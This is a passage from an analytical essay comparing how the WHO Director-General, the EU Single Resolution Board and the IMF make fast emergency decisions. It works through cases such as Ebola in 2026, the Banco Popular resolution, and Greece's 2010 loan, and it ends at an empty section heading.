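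However, the committee is a weak restraint on the Director-General, who chooses its members. Tedros faced no consequences when he went against most members in 2022, although that committee was divided and had given no formal advice. No Director-General has yet declared an emergency after a committee clearly advised against it, so nobody knows whether united opposition would prevent a declaration.

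Another view is that the committee protects the Director-General from criticism. By June 2019 an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed at least 1,346 people over ten months and had just reached Uganda. The committee declined for the third time to advise declaring an international emergency. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was "really nothing to gain" from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. Tedros said he accepted the committee's decision, according to *WHO Under Pressure Over Ebola Response*, although the decision was legally his. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the medical research charity Wellcome, thought a declaration would have been justified and would have brought political support and money. The criticism fell partly on the experts, who don't have to keep dealing with the affected government. In January 2020 a divided committee again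 gave Tedros a reason for waiting. This protection can also benefit the public if it lets a Director-General offend a powerful state by pointing to the advice of independent scientists.

Those who think the committee mostly causes delay can point to the same cases. *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019), from WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), reports that Tedros declared the epidemic an emergency on 17 July 2019. That was 33 days after the June refusal, and the gap was seven days for COVID-19 and 30 for monkeypox. But all three outbreaks got worse in the meantime, and the committee caused the delay only if Tedros would otherwise have acted sooner. The meetings themselves take very little time. The monkeypox committee met on a Thursday, and Tedros declared the emergency that Saturday.

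The Director-General can also delay a decision by not convening a committee, which no one else can do. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene a committee until August, more than four months later. The committee advised a declaration almost at once.

On balance, the committee seems to protect the Director-General from criticism more than it restrains him, and it causes serious delay mainly when he treats its advice as a decision. Designers of a similar arrangement could make this less likely by requiring the executive to publish their own reasons for not acting as well as for acting.

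### The amendments in force since September 2025

Member states adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for all but a few states, some of which had rejected them. Under the amended Regulations, the Director-General still makes the decision, with advice from the committee.

The best-known change is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely, is exceeding the capacity of health systems, and is causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk can satisfy any of these three conditions, so the Director-General need not wait until hospitals are full. The emergency must also require rapid and equitable international action involving whole governments and societies. When the Director-General declares an international emergency,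 he must now also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency.

In 2020 the word "pandemic" had no legal status under the Regulations. WHO began to use it for COVID-19 on 11 March, and many governments took more notice of it than of the formal declaration six weeks earlier. The amendments give the word a legal definition, but the recommendations that follow are no more binding. The new level could have more practical effect under the separate pandemic treaty that states adopted in 2025. The treaty provides for manufacturers to make part of their vaccine production available to WHO in a pandemic emergency, but this depends on an annex about sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines developed from them. In May 2026 governments seemed likely to give themselves another year to negotiate the annex, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026).

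The members who complained in January 2020 had wanted an intermediate alert below a full emergency, but states instead added a level above a full emergency. Early evidence is nearly always uncertain, and a Director-General who has only such evidence still has no formal step short of declaring an emergency.

Smaller amendments deal with information and supplies. If a state refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other states. The Director-General must assess what vaccines and other products countries need and help countries get them. States undertake to support this work, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

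### Ebola in May 2026

Tedros used the amended Regulations in an unexpected way in response to the Ebola outbreak of May 2026. On 15 and 16 May, Uganda confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, in travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo who had no apparent link to each other. In the Congolese province of Ituri, WHO knew of eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, for which there is no approved vaccine or treatment. Eight of the first 13 samples tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak.

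Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared an emergency early on Sunday 17 May, before any committee had met. In his statement, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he cited the paragraph of Article 12 that covers cases in which the affected states agree, and determined that the event was not a pandemic emergency. Two days later he told the annual assembly of member states that he "did not do this lightly", according to UN Geneva's *WHO Director General update on Ebola in DRC and Uganda* (2026).

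The 2005 text allowed this shortcut even before the amendments. But Article 12 also lists the committee's advice among the matters he must consider, and on 17 May he had none. The two provisions can probably be reconciled by reading Article 12 as requiring him to consider the advice only when he has it, though a stricter reader could object that the article makes no such exception. Since both affected states and then the committee agreed with him, nobody had much reason to raise that objection.

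The committee met on 19 May and supported the declaration. Declaring without waiting for it had saved about two days. Tedros had to hear the committee before making temporary recommendations, so he published provisional "WHO advice" with the declaration and issued the recommendations on 22 May. In the recommendations, which appear in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), he asked the two affected countries to screen departing travellers and to stop cases and their contacts from travelling abroad except for medical evacuation. He did not recommend that other countries suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers, and he asked every state to report on its progress each quarter.

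Two days is short compared with the time before anyone raised the alarm. CBS News' *WHO says Ebola not a "pandemic emergency"* reported that a WHO specialist thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said WHO had been "a little late" in identifying it. Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the Regulations, since WHO supports countries in an outbreak and does not replace them. He was right about the law, and a faster way of declaring emergencies could not have shortened those two months.

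### No money and no power to compel

Unlike the ECB, the Director-General cannot create money. By 20 May 2026, Tedros had released $3.9 million from WHO's emergency fund for the Ebola response (WHO, 2026). He depended on governments for anything larger, and WHO's budget had recently shrunk by about 21 per cent, or nearly $1 billion. CNA also reports that the United States, which had announced its withdrawal, owed about $260 million in dues. A declaration may persuade donors to give, as the supporters hoped in 2022, but it does not oblige them to.

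He cannot compel governments either. In January 2020 he advised against restricting travel to or from China, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been there. The Regulations contain no penalty for a state that ignores a recommendation, hides an outbreak or turns away WHO's investigators. Governments might not have let one person declare emergencies if his declarations had bound them, and he can easily act quickly partly because the declarations commit governments to so little.

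The Ebola epidemic showed how much depends on the states after an emergency is declared. The declaration covered Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from the same day. By late August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, while the committee considered the epidemic's growth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo a matter of "grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda started with only two imported cases, however, and the Congolese province of Ituri was in an armed conflict that had recently displaced more than 100,000 people. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces.

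## An agency that decides overnight unless political bodies object: the Single Resolution Board

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency in Brussels, decides what happens to a large euro area bank when it fails. It has less freedom than the ECB, which needs nobody's consent, but its decisions are binding, unlike the WHO Director-General's. The Board can wipe out a bank's shareholders and sell the bank to a competitor in one night. However, the decision takes effect only after it has passed the European Commission and, in some cases, the Council of the EU (where national governments vote), which have 24 hours to review it.

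An ordinary company that cannot pay its debts goes through insolvency proceedings, which may take years. A bank cannot wait that long, because its debts include the money its customers need for wages and rent. In the 2008 crisis, many governments rescued banks with public money instead. In 2014 the EU adopted an alternative called resolution, in which an authority takes control of the bank, imposes losses on its shareholders and some of its creditors, and keeps the important parts running, for instance by selling the whole business to a healthy bank. The authority has to finish before branches and markets open, since customers who learn that their bank is failing will withdraw whatever they can. That leaves about sixty hours if the bank fails on a Friday evening and about twelve if it fails on a Tuesday evening.

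### The procedure in Article 18

Article 18 of Regulation 806/2014 sets out the procedure, and Lexparency's *Article 18* (2014) reproduces the text as it stood before a 2026 reform.

The ECB, which also supervises the largest banks, normally starts the process by finding that a bank is "failing or likely to fail". A bank meets this test if it no longer satisfies the conditions of its licence, if its debts exceed its assets, or if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or if any of these will happen in the near future. It also meets the test if it needs certain kinds of public support. The ECB must consult the Board before it makes the finding. If the ECB hesitates, the Board can make the finding itself, but only after telling the ECB and waiting up to three calendar days. This power guards against a supervisor that is reluctant to admit that one of its banks is failing, but three days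 is too long once a bank run has started.

The Board must also find that there is no reasonable prospect of private investors or the supervisor preventing the failure in time. Resolution must be necessary in the public interest too, meaning that ordinary insolvency would do less to protect such things as deposits, essential banking services and financial stability. If the bank meets all these conditions, the Board must adopt a resolution scheme. The scheme puts the bank under resolution and specifies which tools will be used and how much money will come from the bank-financed Single Resolution Fund.

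The clock starts when the Board sends the scheme to the Commission:

- Within 12 hours, the Commission may propose that the Council object on the ground that resolution is not in the public interest. It may also ask the Council to approve or reject a material change in the amount taken from the Fund.
- Within 24 hours, the Commission must endorse the scheme or object to its other discretionary aspects, such as the choice of tools. The Council, if the Commission has involved it, must vote within the same 24 hours, by simple majority.
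- If the Commission objects, or the Council approves a change in the amount, the Board has eight hours to rewrite the scheme accordingly. If the Council objects on public interest grounds, the bank goes into an orderly winding-up under national law.

Both bodies must give reasons for an objection. The Council cannot act on its own initiative, so a government that opposes a scheme has 12 hours to persuade the Commission and then needs a majority of the other governments. The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016/228* (2016) provides for a written vote because the deadline is tight, so ministers would not have to meet.

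The Board's decision does not take effect during the objection window, whereas a challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless states vote to stop it. According to a European Parliament summary, a scheme enters into force within 24 hours unless the Council objects, so the Council can let one through by doing nothing. The Commission's silence, however, would probably block a scheme. Although Article 18 makes entry into force depend on the absence of objections, it also obliges the Commission to endorse or object, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that the Commission's endorsement is essential.

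The objection window can also close before its 24 hours are up, because nobody is left who can object once the Commission has endorsed a scheme without involving the Council. Otherwise the arrangement would hardly work on a weeknight, when the decision has to be made overnight.

### The Meroni doctrine

EU legislators built this procedure because they believed the treaties did not let them give an agency the final decision. They created the Board through ordinary legislation, whereas the treaties establish the ECB, and the 1958 judgment in *Meroni v High Authority* limits the powers that EU institutions may delegate to bodies like the Board. In that case, an Italian steel company challenged charges for a scheme that subsidized scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let outside bodies run the scheme.

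The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check strictly against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy. Delegating such discretion replaces the institution's choices with the delegate's and so brings about an "actual transfer of responsibility". The Court of Justice of the European Union recalls in its digest of a 2024 judgment that it was not enough for the High Authority to keep the right to refuse approval of the bodies' decisions.

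A mere veto over the Board's schemes might therefore have failed the same test, which helps to explain the eight-hour rule. The Commission and the Council can replace the Board's assessment with their own, and the Board must then rewrite the scheme to match. In the 2024 judgment, the Court relied partly on this power when it held that Article 18 avoids a transfer of responsibility. The Board applies the conditions and chooses the tools, while the Commission or the Council makes the final assessment of the discretionary aspects, which involve weighing financial stability against national budgets and the interests of shareholders and creditors. The Council has a role because resolution can affect governments' budgets, according to a recital of the regulation quoted in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024).

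### Banco Popular, June 2017

The Board first used the procedure on Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with assets of about €148 billion that lent heavily to small businesses. *The resolution of Banco Popular* (Mesnard, Margerit and Magnus, 2017), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the bank's decline. Bad property loans caused a loss of €3.5 billion in 2016. In April 2017 the bank corrected its accounts and its chief executive left. By May it was talking to possible buyers.

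On 31 May Reuters reported that Elke König, the Board's chair, had warned EU officials that the bank might have to be wound down if it found no buyer. The next day some of the bank's bonds were trading at distressed prices. On Saturday 3 June the Board decided that Spain's resolution authority, the FROB, should open a tender for the bank. Mesnard and colleagues take this as a sign that a draft scheme was already under discussion. Bidders could prepare quickly because they had studied the bank's books during its own search for a buyer.

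Depositors, including Spanish local authorities, withdrew large sums on the Monday and Tuesday. According to press reports, the bank sought €3.6 billion in emergency loans over the two days and then ran short of collateral. The times below come from Mesnard and colleagues and from the Commission's decision.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 June, 15:30 | The bank runs out of liquidity and notifies the Spanish supervisor |
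| 21:30 | The ECB has concluded that the bank is failing or likely to fail |
| Overnight | The FROB completes the sale process, in which only Santander meets the requirements |
| Wednesday 7 June, 05:13 | The Board sends its scheme to the Commission |
| 06:00 | Santander learns that its offer has succeeded |
| 07:00 | The parties sign |
| During the day | The Commission's endorsement and the FROB's implementing decision both bear this date |

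Santander, a much larger Spanish bank, paid one euro for Popular. The Board cancelled Popular's ordinary shares and the bonds that were first in line to absorb losses. It converted a safer class of bonds into new shares, which went to Santander. The two classes of bonds totalled about €2 billion. An independent expert had provisionally valued Popular at between minus €2 billion and minus €8.2 billion. Depositors lost nothing, and the Single Resolution Board (2017) stressed that the sale had used no public funds. Santander said it would raise €7 billion in new capital, partly to cover Popular's bad loans.

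The law professor Jens-Hinrich Binder praised the speed but thought the case was easy. Binder (2017) points out in *Wunderkind is Walking?* that the bank had a fairly simple structure, that markets were recovering, and above all that a competitor was willing to take over the whole business. Without a buyer, the Board would have had to rebuild the bank's capital at its creditors' expense, which is much more complicated. The two bodies that could object also had less to dispute, because the scheme took nothing from the Fund. The Council could therefore have objected only on public interest grounds.

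### Whether the Commission really checked

The European Commission's endorsement, *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017), fills a single page. Its five short recitals state when the scheme arrived, what it contains, and that the Commission agrees with it, in particular with the Board's reasons on the public interest, but they add no analysis. One recital mistakenly cites Article 5 of the regulation for the public interest test, which is in Article 18, and the Commission published a correction six months later. The decision does not give the time of the endorsement. If the Commission endorsed the scheme before Santander signed, it had less than two hours to consider a sale based on valuations that differed by more than €6 billion.

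The Commission already knew about the case before 05:13, so its check may have been more than the formality this document alone suggests. A Commission representative attends the Board's meetings as a permanent observer, who may join the debate and see every document, and the Board must tell the Commission about its preparations. Binder thinks informal negotiations between the various bodies must have gone on for much longer than that night, and he sees nothing wrong with that. An official who had followed the case since 3 June could have checked fairly quickly whether the final text contained anything unexpected.

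The Commission therefore probably had a real chance to influence the scheme, but mostly before the window opened. By 05:13 an objection would have been very damaging, because the Board could have taken until the afternoon or later to rewrite the scheme and the bank had no cash to open in the meantime. In its 2024 judgment, the Court held that the discretionary aspects of a scheme are "inextricably linked" to the technical ones, so the Commission can hardly judge the discretionary aspects without working through the technical ones. Few people could do that in the time available.

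Early contacts leave little public record, so a shareholder cannot find out whether the observer changed anything. They also increase the risk of a leak, because more officials know that a bank is in trouble. In Binder's view, leaks had already caused depositors and investors to panic before the Board acted.

Neither the Commission nor the Council objected to any of the three schemes that the Board adopted between 2017 and 2022. The Board may write schemes that it knows both institutions will accept, which is how a good check should work, or the institutions may be unwilling to object when that would mean closing a bank by morning. Three cases are too few to tell. In 2017 the objection window did make the Commission legally responsible for the result, as became clear when investors sued.

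### The investors' lawsuits

On 1 June 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed five actions by investors who had lost their money, according to Agence Europe's *General Court of EU dismisses appeals against Banco Popular resolution scheme*. In one case, 20 investors sought compensation and complained that the authorities had neither heard them before the decision nor explained it properly. The General Court (2022) rejected all their claims and ordered them to pay the costs of the Commission, the Board and Santander.

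The judges accepted that urgency and confidentiality could justify acting without a hearing. Shareholders who heard that the Board was about to act could have sold their shares or told others, which would have made the run worse. The legislators had foreseen this and warned in a recital to the regulation that news of the authorities merely examining a bank may harm it. The court also accepted the provisional valuation, since the regulation allows one when there is no time for a full valuation. This reasoning is hard to fault, but it means that the owners of a failing bank will hardly ever get a hearing before the decision, because a hearing on 3 June would have been just as dangerous as one on 6 June.

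The General Court had also treated the Board's scheme as an act that investors could challenge in its own right. The Commission appealed on this point in a case that two foundations had brought against the Board alone, even though the foundations had lost. It had good reason to appeal, because a scheme with legal force of its own would have been difficult to reconcile with *Meroni*. On 18 June 2024 the Court of Justice agreed with the Commission (case C-551/22 P). It held that the scheme had no binding effect until the endorsement, and that it is therefore "the Commission, and not the SRB, which must answer" for it in court. Investors can still challenge the scheme's contents, but only by suing the Commission, which adopts the Board's reasons as its own when it endorses the scheme.

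The Commission therefore has to defend the whole scheme in court, although it wrote only one page about it, because the Board, which did most of the work, cannot be sued for annulment. This gives the Commission a motive to examine the next scheme more closely.

In October 2024, more than seven years after the sale, the Court of Justice also dismissed an appeal by Aeris Invest, a Luxembourg company that had sued both bodies. Aeris had argued, among other things, that the Board had been careless, given inadequate reasons and violated shareholders' right to property. Other cases concerned compensation. The Board decided in 2020, after a further valuation, that investors would have done no better in an ordinary insolvency and were owed nothing, and the General Court upheld this decision in 2023.

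Some investors instead sued Santander over what Banco Popular had told them before it failed. The Court of Justice largely ruled out such claims in 2022 and 2024, but in a later case it distinguished shareholders' claims brought before the resolution from those brought afterwards, as Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union distinguishes between actions brought by shareholders* reports. Such rulings affect how fast the Board can act, because a bank will be slow to bid overnight for a competitor if it might also take on legal liabilities of unknown size.

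### Sberbank Europe, 2022

The Board's next two schemes concerned subsidiaries of Sberbank Europe, an Austrian bank owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Mondaq's *No Standing Without Direct Legal Effect* describes how the Croatian subsidiary quickly began to run out of liquidity after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within days the ECB found that the Austrian parent and its Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries were failing or likely to fail.

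This time the authorities suspended most payments by the three banks for about two days, using a power legislators had added in 2019, rather than trying to finish in one night. On 1 March the Board sold the Croatian and Slovenian banks to local competitors and left the Austrian parent to be dealt with under national law. The suspension gave everyone time they had lacked in 2017, but customers lost access to most of their money while it lasted. It was also easier to justify because everyone already knew why the banks were in trouble. Suspending payments at a bank whose problems were still secret could spread panic to other banks.

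The Russian parent bank in Moscow went to court over the two subsidiaries and lost. In one of two parallel rulings of 15 May 2025, the Court of Justice (*Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)*, 2025) treated the Board's scheme as a preparatory act that nobody could challenge, in line with the 2024 ruling. It also found that the Commission's endorsement did not directly concern the Russian bank, which owned the subsidiaries only through the Austrian company. That company brought its own action over the Slovenian bank. The General Court (2025) ruled on it in November 2025, more than three and a half years after the contested decision, which had taken days.

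### Deciding not to act

The Board's decision to leave the Austrian parent to national law did not go to the Commission or the Council, because under Article 18 only resolution schemes go to them. A case about ABLV, a Latvian bank, settled whether the Board could lawfully take such a decision alone. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury proposed measures against ABLV over money laundering, and the bank could no longer make payments in dollars. Ten days later the ECB found that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, and the Board concluded the same day that resolving it was not in the public interest. ABLV argued that the Board had no power to make a formal decision of this kind.

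The Court of Justice rejected the argument on 11 December 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the Court's main reason was that the Board exercises less discretion when it declines to act, because it only has to find that one of the conditions is missing and need not choose any tools. A refusal also commits no money and imposes no measures by itself, because it only ends the procedure. In a statement by the Single Resolution Board, its current chair, Dominique Laboureix, welcomed the confirmation that the Board can refuse "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

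The ruling makes refusals quick and clear, but its logic is open to question. Governments may use the objection window to overrule the Board when it finds that resolution is in the public interest, because the question is sensitive enough to need political control, but they may not overrule it when it applies the same test and finds the opposite. Yet a refusal can matter as much to customers and staff as a resolution scheme, since a failing bank that the Board does not resolve will usually close.

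### The reform of 2026

The European Parliament and Council's regulation *amending Regulation (EU) No 806/2014 as regards early intervention measures* (2026) changed the procedure on 30 March 2026. The legislators had concluded that authorities seldom used resolution and that taxpayers were still paying for failures, especially of smaller banks. Under the old test, the Board could find resolution in the public interest only if ordinary insolvency would protect the public less well. The new test favours resolution where the two would do equally well, as long as insolvency would put at least one of resolution's aims at risk.

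Much of the reform concerns the time before the night of the decision. The ECB must warn the Board as early as possible when there is a material risk that a bank will fail, and the two must then meet regularly. The Board may offer the bank to possible buyers before anyone has found that it is failing, and may have a national authority draft a preliminary scheme. It must tell the Commission about these steps without delay. These rules give a firmer legal basis to preparations like those made before the sale of Banco Popular. They should leave less to do on the night itself, but more people will know about a bank's troubles for longer. The Board may also instruct national authorities to suspend a failing bank's payments, as they did in 2022.

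The window stays at 24 hours, with 12 for involving the Council, but the Commission has more to do in that time. Previously, if a scheme needed money from a government or from the Fund, the Commission had to approve that aid before the Board could adopt the scheme. Under the new rules, the Board may adopt the scheme first, and the Commission can object within the 24 hours if the aid would distort competition in the EU's internal market. This removes a possible delay. The legislators also want the two bodies to share information about Fund money early so that the Commission can start its assessment before it receives the scheme.

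## A management that prepares and a board that votes within days: the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are running out of the foreign currency they need for imports and debts. Its 191 member governments decide on each loan together, through a board of their representatives. They delegate only the preparation to the Managing Director and her staff, who negotiate with the borrower and write the proposal. In an emergency, the board can vote two or three days after receiving the proposal.

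### The Executive Board and the Managing Director

The IMF's founders avoided the delay of calling a meeting by requiring its Executive Board to work in continuous session at headquarters. The 25 directors live in Washington, work full time and usually meet several times a week. Most take instructions from the governments that chose them, but they can get those instructions by telephone.

Each country's votes depend mainly on its quota, the sum it pays into the IMF, which roughly reflects the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and Japan and China about 6 per cent each. The largest members each have their own director, while the others form groups that share a director, who must cast the group's votes as a block. A loan needs a simple majority of the votes cast, so no country can veto it. By itself, the United States can block only the few decisions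 that need an 85 per cent majority, such as a change in quotas. Directors seldom vote formally, because the chair usually sums up the sense of the meeting, but they can all work out how a vote would go.

The Board chooses the Managing Director for a renewable five-year term and can dismiss her. Kristalina Georgieva has held the post since 2019. Neither she nor her staff may take instructions from governments. She chairs the Board but votes only to break a tie. Her influence comes from directing the staff and preparing the agenda. Board members can ask to add an item, but they don't negotiate loans, so in practice the Board votes on a loan only if she recommends it. The Board hardly ever rejects one, probably in part because she finds out beforehand what a majority will accept.

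The IMF usually works at an unhurried pace. The Rio Times' *Egypt Awaits IMF Board Vote on US$2.3B* (2026) reports that staff and Egyptian officials agreed on the final review of Egypt's loan programme on 18 November 2026, and that the prime minister expected a Board meeting before mid-December. Egypt gets no money until the Board approves, whereas the Single Resolution Board's schemes can go ahead if the Council of the EU does nothing. Uncontroversial IMF proposals, however, can pass without a meeting if no director asks for one by a deadline.

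### The Emergency Financing Mechanism of 1995

Mexico's currency collapsed in December 1994. On 1 February 1995 the Board approved almost $18 billion for the country, more than half of it added at the last moment. Several European directors abstained because their governments felt they had not been properly consulted. G7 leaders then asked for a regular emergency procedure, and the Board agreed on one that September.

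Although it is called the Emergency Financing Mechanism, it has no money of its own. According to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (1995), directors regarded it as "an emergency procedure rather than a new financing mechanism". It works as follows:

1. Management makes an initial judgment, in consultation with the Board, that a country faces a truly exceptional threat to its financial stability and needs a rapid loan. The country must be ready to negotiate at once and normally has to take some measures before it receives any money.
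2. Management immediately tells the Board that it intends to use the procedure, and gives it a first outline of the response and a likely timetable. A short written report on the country's economy follows as soon as feasible.
3. During the talks, management regularly briefs the directors on progress, the probable size of the loan and its effect on the IMF's own funds. The directors can give guidance at this stage.
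4. Once staff and the government have agreed, staff aim to send the documents to the Board within about five days.
5. The Board can vote 48 to 72 hours later, instead of after the normal two weeks.
6. Staff then watch the country closely and normally carry out a full review within one or two months, so that the Board can adjust the programme.

The directors disagreed about what should count as an emergency. Some worried that there were no objective criteria, and others replied that nobody could describe the next crisis in advance. A number of them wanted to reserve the procedure for crises that might spread to other countries, but most thought this too narrow. They left the first judgment to management and asked for early and frequent briefings in return. This is a sensible arrangement for a board whose members are always available, but it would be much less useful to a council that meets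 twice a year.

The briefings also make the short deadline workable, because a director who has followed the talks for two weeks can check the final documents in two days, much as the European Commission's observer could follow the preparations for Banco Popular. Directors who have heard little are in a much weaker position, and those from large countries have bigger offices and finance ministries to help them.

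The procedure sets no time limit on the talks, but they can be quick when both sides are desperate. South Korea announced on 21 November 1997 that it would ask for help, and the Board approved about $21 billion on 4 December, the day after the government signed its letter of intent. The IMF also used the procedure that year for Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, and then for Turkey in 2001, for seven countries hit by the global financial crisis and its aftermath, and for Argentina in 2018.

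### Greece in May 2010

Greece, one of those seven, had to repay roughly €9 billion of bonds on 19 May 2010 and could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford. It asked for help on 23 April and agreed on a programme with IMF staff and the European institutions on 2 May. The Executive Board met on Sunday 9 May, the same day the European Central Bank decided to buy government bonds, and approved a loan of €30 billion. Euro area governments promised another €80 billion.

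The loan did not fit the IMF's rules. In 2002, after Argentina had borrowed heavily from the IMF and then defaulted, the Board had set conditions for unusually large loans. One was a high probability that the borrower's debt was sustainable, meaning that the country could keep paying it without restructuring. This condition was supposed to stop the IMF from giving in when powerful members pressed it to lend to a bankrupt country.

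Staff could not say this about Greece. Management could have asked Greece to restructure its debts first, but European governments feared that losses would spread to banks in other countries. Management instead wrote an exception into the loan documents. A country whose debt did not meet the test could still receive an exceptionally large loan if there was a high risk of international spillovers. When the directors approved the loan, they also approved the exception, which applied to future borrowers too.

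At the meeting, several directors doubted that the programme would work, and some asked why private creditors were not sharing the losses. But a director who objected to the new exception could block it only by opposing the loan, ten days before the bonds fell due. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Board rather than to management, concluded in 2016 that the change had bypassed the careful review such decisions normally receive. It also found that management had involved the Board only perfunctorily in the early stages, although early involvement was the main safeguard in the 1995 procedure.

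A longer deadline might not have changed the result. The United States and the EU countries, which together had close to half the votes, wanted the loan and had good reason to fear a default in the middle of a panic. With more time, though, the other directors could have insisted on discussing the rule separately, and its supporters would have had to explain why an exception for Greece should be open to everyone. The IMF later used the exception for Ireland and Portugal and abolished it only in January 2016. Greece's private creditors took large losses in 2012 anyway, after many of them had been repaid in full with official money.

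In the Greek case, the Board had the documents and the authority to refuse, but it could no longer refuse one part of the proposal without refusing the rest. A minimum reading time would therefore not have fixed the problem. Requiring a separate vote on any change of rule would have added perhaps an hour.

### Rapid loans are a different thing

The 1995 procedure speeds up the vote on a loan programme, under which the IMF normally pays in instalments as the borrower meets its conditions. The IMF also makes two kinds of emergency loan without such a programme. The Rapid Credit Facility, created in 2010, lends cheaply to low-income countries, and the Rapid Financing Instrument, created in 2011, is open to all members.

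*Operational Aspects of IMF Emergency Financing in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Kincaid, Cohen-Setton and Li, 2023) explains that the borrower receives the whole loan at once and has no further conditions to meet afterwards. To qualify, a country must urgently need foreign currency. It must also be the case either that the need is expected to pass within a year without major policy changes, or that the country cannot carry out a full programme at the time. This second requirement is meant to stop governments from choosing the loan with the fewest conditions. The amounts are also limited. Before the pandemic, a country could normally borrow up to half of its quota in a year.

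These loans save time because staff and the government have much less to negotiate. The Board must still approve each one, and the Managing Director still decides whether to recommend it. She may first ask for "prior actions", such as publishing government contracts or cutting spending commitments, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Provision of Fund Financing*. A country that badly needs the money has little choice but to comply, so she has considerable discretion.

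### The pandemic procedures of April 2020

In early April 2020, about 80 countries were expecting to ask the IMF for help. IMF staff found that the fund's rapid loans had not been very fast until then. *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund's Emergency Financing* (2020) gives an average lag of three to four months between a shock and the payment. Even the fastest payment, to Mozambique in 2019, had taken over three weeks.

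Staff proposed that directors normally have four business days to consider a request for a rapid loan. This was longer than the 48 to 72 hours allowed under the 1995 procedure, but the rapid loans lacked some of that procedure's other safeguards. Directors would be told of the planned meeting at least six business days ahead. Staff could use templates and write shorter reports, and departments had two days instead of three to review them. Management cut its review of the initial policy notes from three days to 12 hours and promised to clear the final reports within 24 hours.

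The Managing Director could propose activating the procedures if she determined, informed by the World Health Organization's assessment, that a life-threatening pandemic was severely disrupting members' economies. Activation required the Board's approval. The procedures would expire after three months unless the Board renewed them, and the Board could end them sooner. The Board adopted and activated them on 6 April, five days after staff had finished their paper, and on 1 July extended them to 5 October. The IMF's decision of the same title (2020), as amended on 1 July, gives directors five business days rather than four.

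Cutting two weeks to four business days saves about a week, which is not much out of three or four months. The average lag includes the time before a government asked for help and the time it spent talking to staff, and a faster vote shortens neither. The Board approved the first pandemic loan, to Kyrgyzstan, on 26 March, before the new procedures existed. The new procedures probably mattered more for handling dozens of requests at once than for speeding up any one of them. A rapid loan typically took three or four weeks to process during the pandemic, but South Africa's took 12, because its government disagreed with staff about budget commitments and wanted to build political support at home.

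### What the evaluators found

The IMF supported a record 62 countries in the first three months of the pandemic, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Emergency Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) describes the response as agile and effective. By the end of 2021 the Board had approved 88 requests for rapid loans worth $29 billion. Governments valued receiving money while other donors were still preparing theirs, and the evaluators found evidence that it had softened the fall in output.

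The evaluators also found that speed caused several problems in the part of the process that management controls. Many members did not feel adequately consulted on the overall strategy in the first weeks. The Board was voting on individual loans, but by then management had largely decided how the IMF would respond. The evaluators thought an early discussion with the full Board would have given members more of a stake in the strategy and might have shown support for a special pandemic facility.

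Management also asked for less in return. Before the pandemic, about 30 per cent of requests for rapid loans had included prior actions. The share fell to 5 per cent for loans approved before June 2020 and then rose to 25 per cent. Kincaid and colleagues found that promises to audit pandemic spending and publish contracts became standard only in May 2020, when the Board had already approved almost half of all the requests. Staff were responding to directors' growing concern about misuse, but the Board did not formally endorse guidance on these safeguards until October.

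The quality of the IMF's loans got worse. Its outstanding cheap loans to low-income countries more than doubled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and so did the amount owed by countries that were unable to pay their debts or at high risk of becoming so. Staff did little analysis of these risks in the first months and gave them more attention by mid-2020, after the Board had approved most of the requests. No wave of missed payments to the IMF followed, but this is weak evidence that the loans were sound, because the repayment periods are long. A lender has to take risks in a pandemic to do its job, so some decline in loan quality was unavoidable, but the delay in assessing the risks is harder to defend.

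In a survey, 30 per cent of the staff who had worked on these requests felt that access to the loans had been uneven. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office judged that decisions had followed the letter of the rules, but that some countries got the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases and others did not. It attributed this partly to political considerations among major shareholders. The uneven treatment seems to have delayed or limited a loan in a few cases, but the evaluators did not consider the problem widespread.

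Iran may be the clearest example of how such politics could work, although the evidence is incomplete. It asked for about $5 billion in March 2020, and the US government publicly opposed the loan. The United States did not have enough votes to block the loan alone, but the request never came to a vote, so no government had to record its position. The evaluators list Iran among the countries that received nothing because of concerns about policy or governance, and also among those whose cases drew complaints of uneven treatment. Outsiders can't tell how genuine the concerns were. A rule requiring management to bring every formal request to the Board within a fixed time, with a recommendation for or against, would at least make refusals visible, but it might also humiliate governments that would prefer to be refused privately.

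### The Middle East war of 2026

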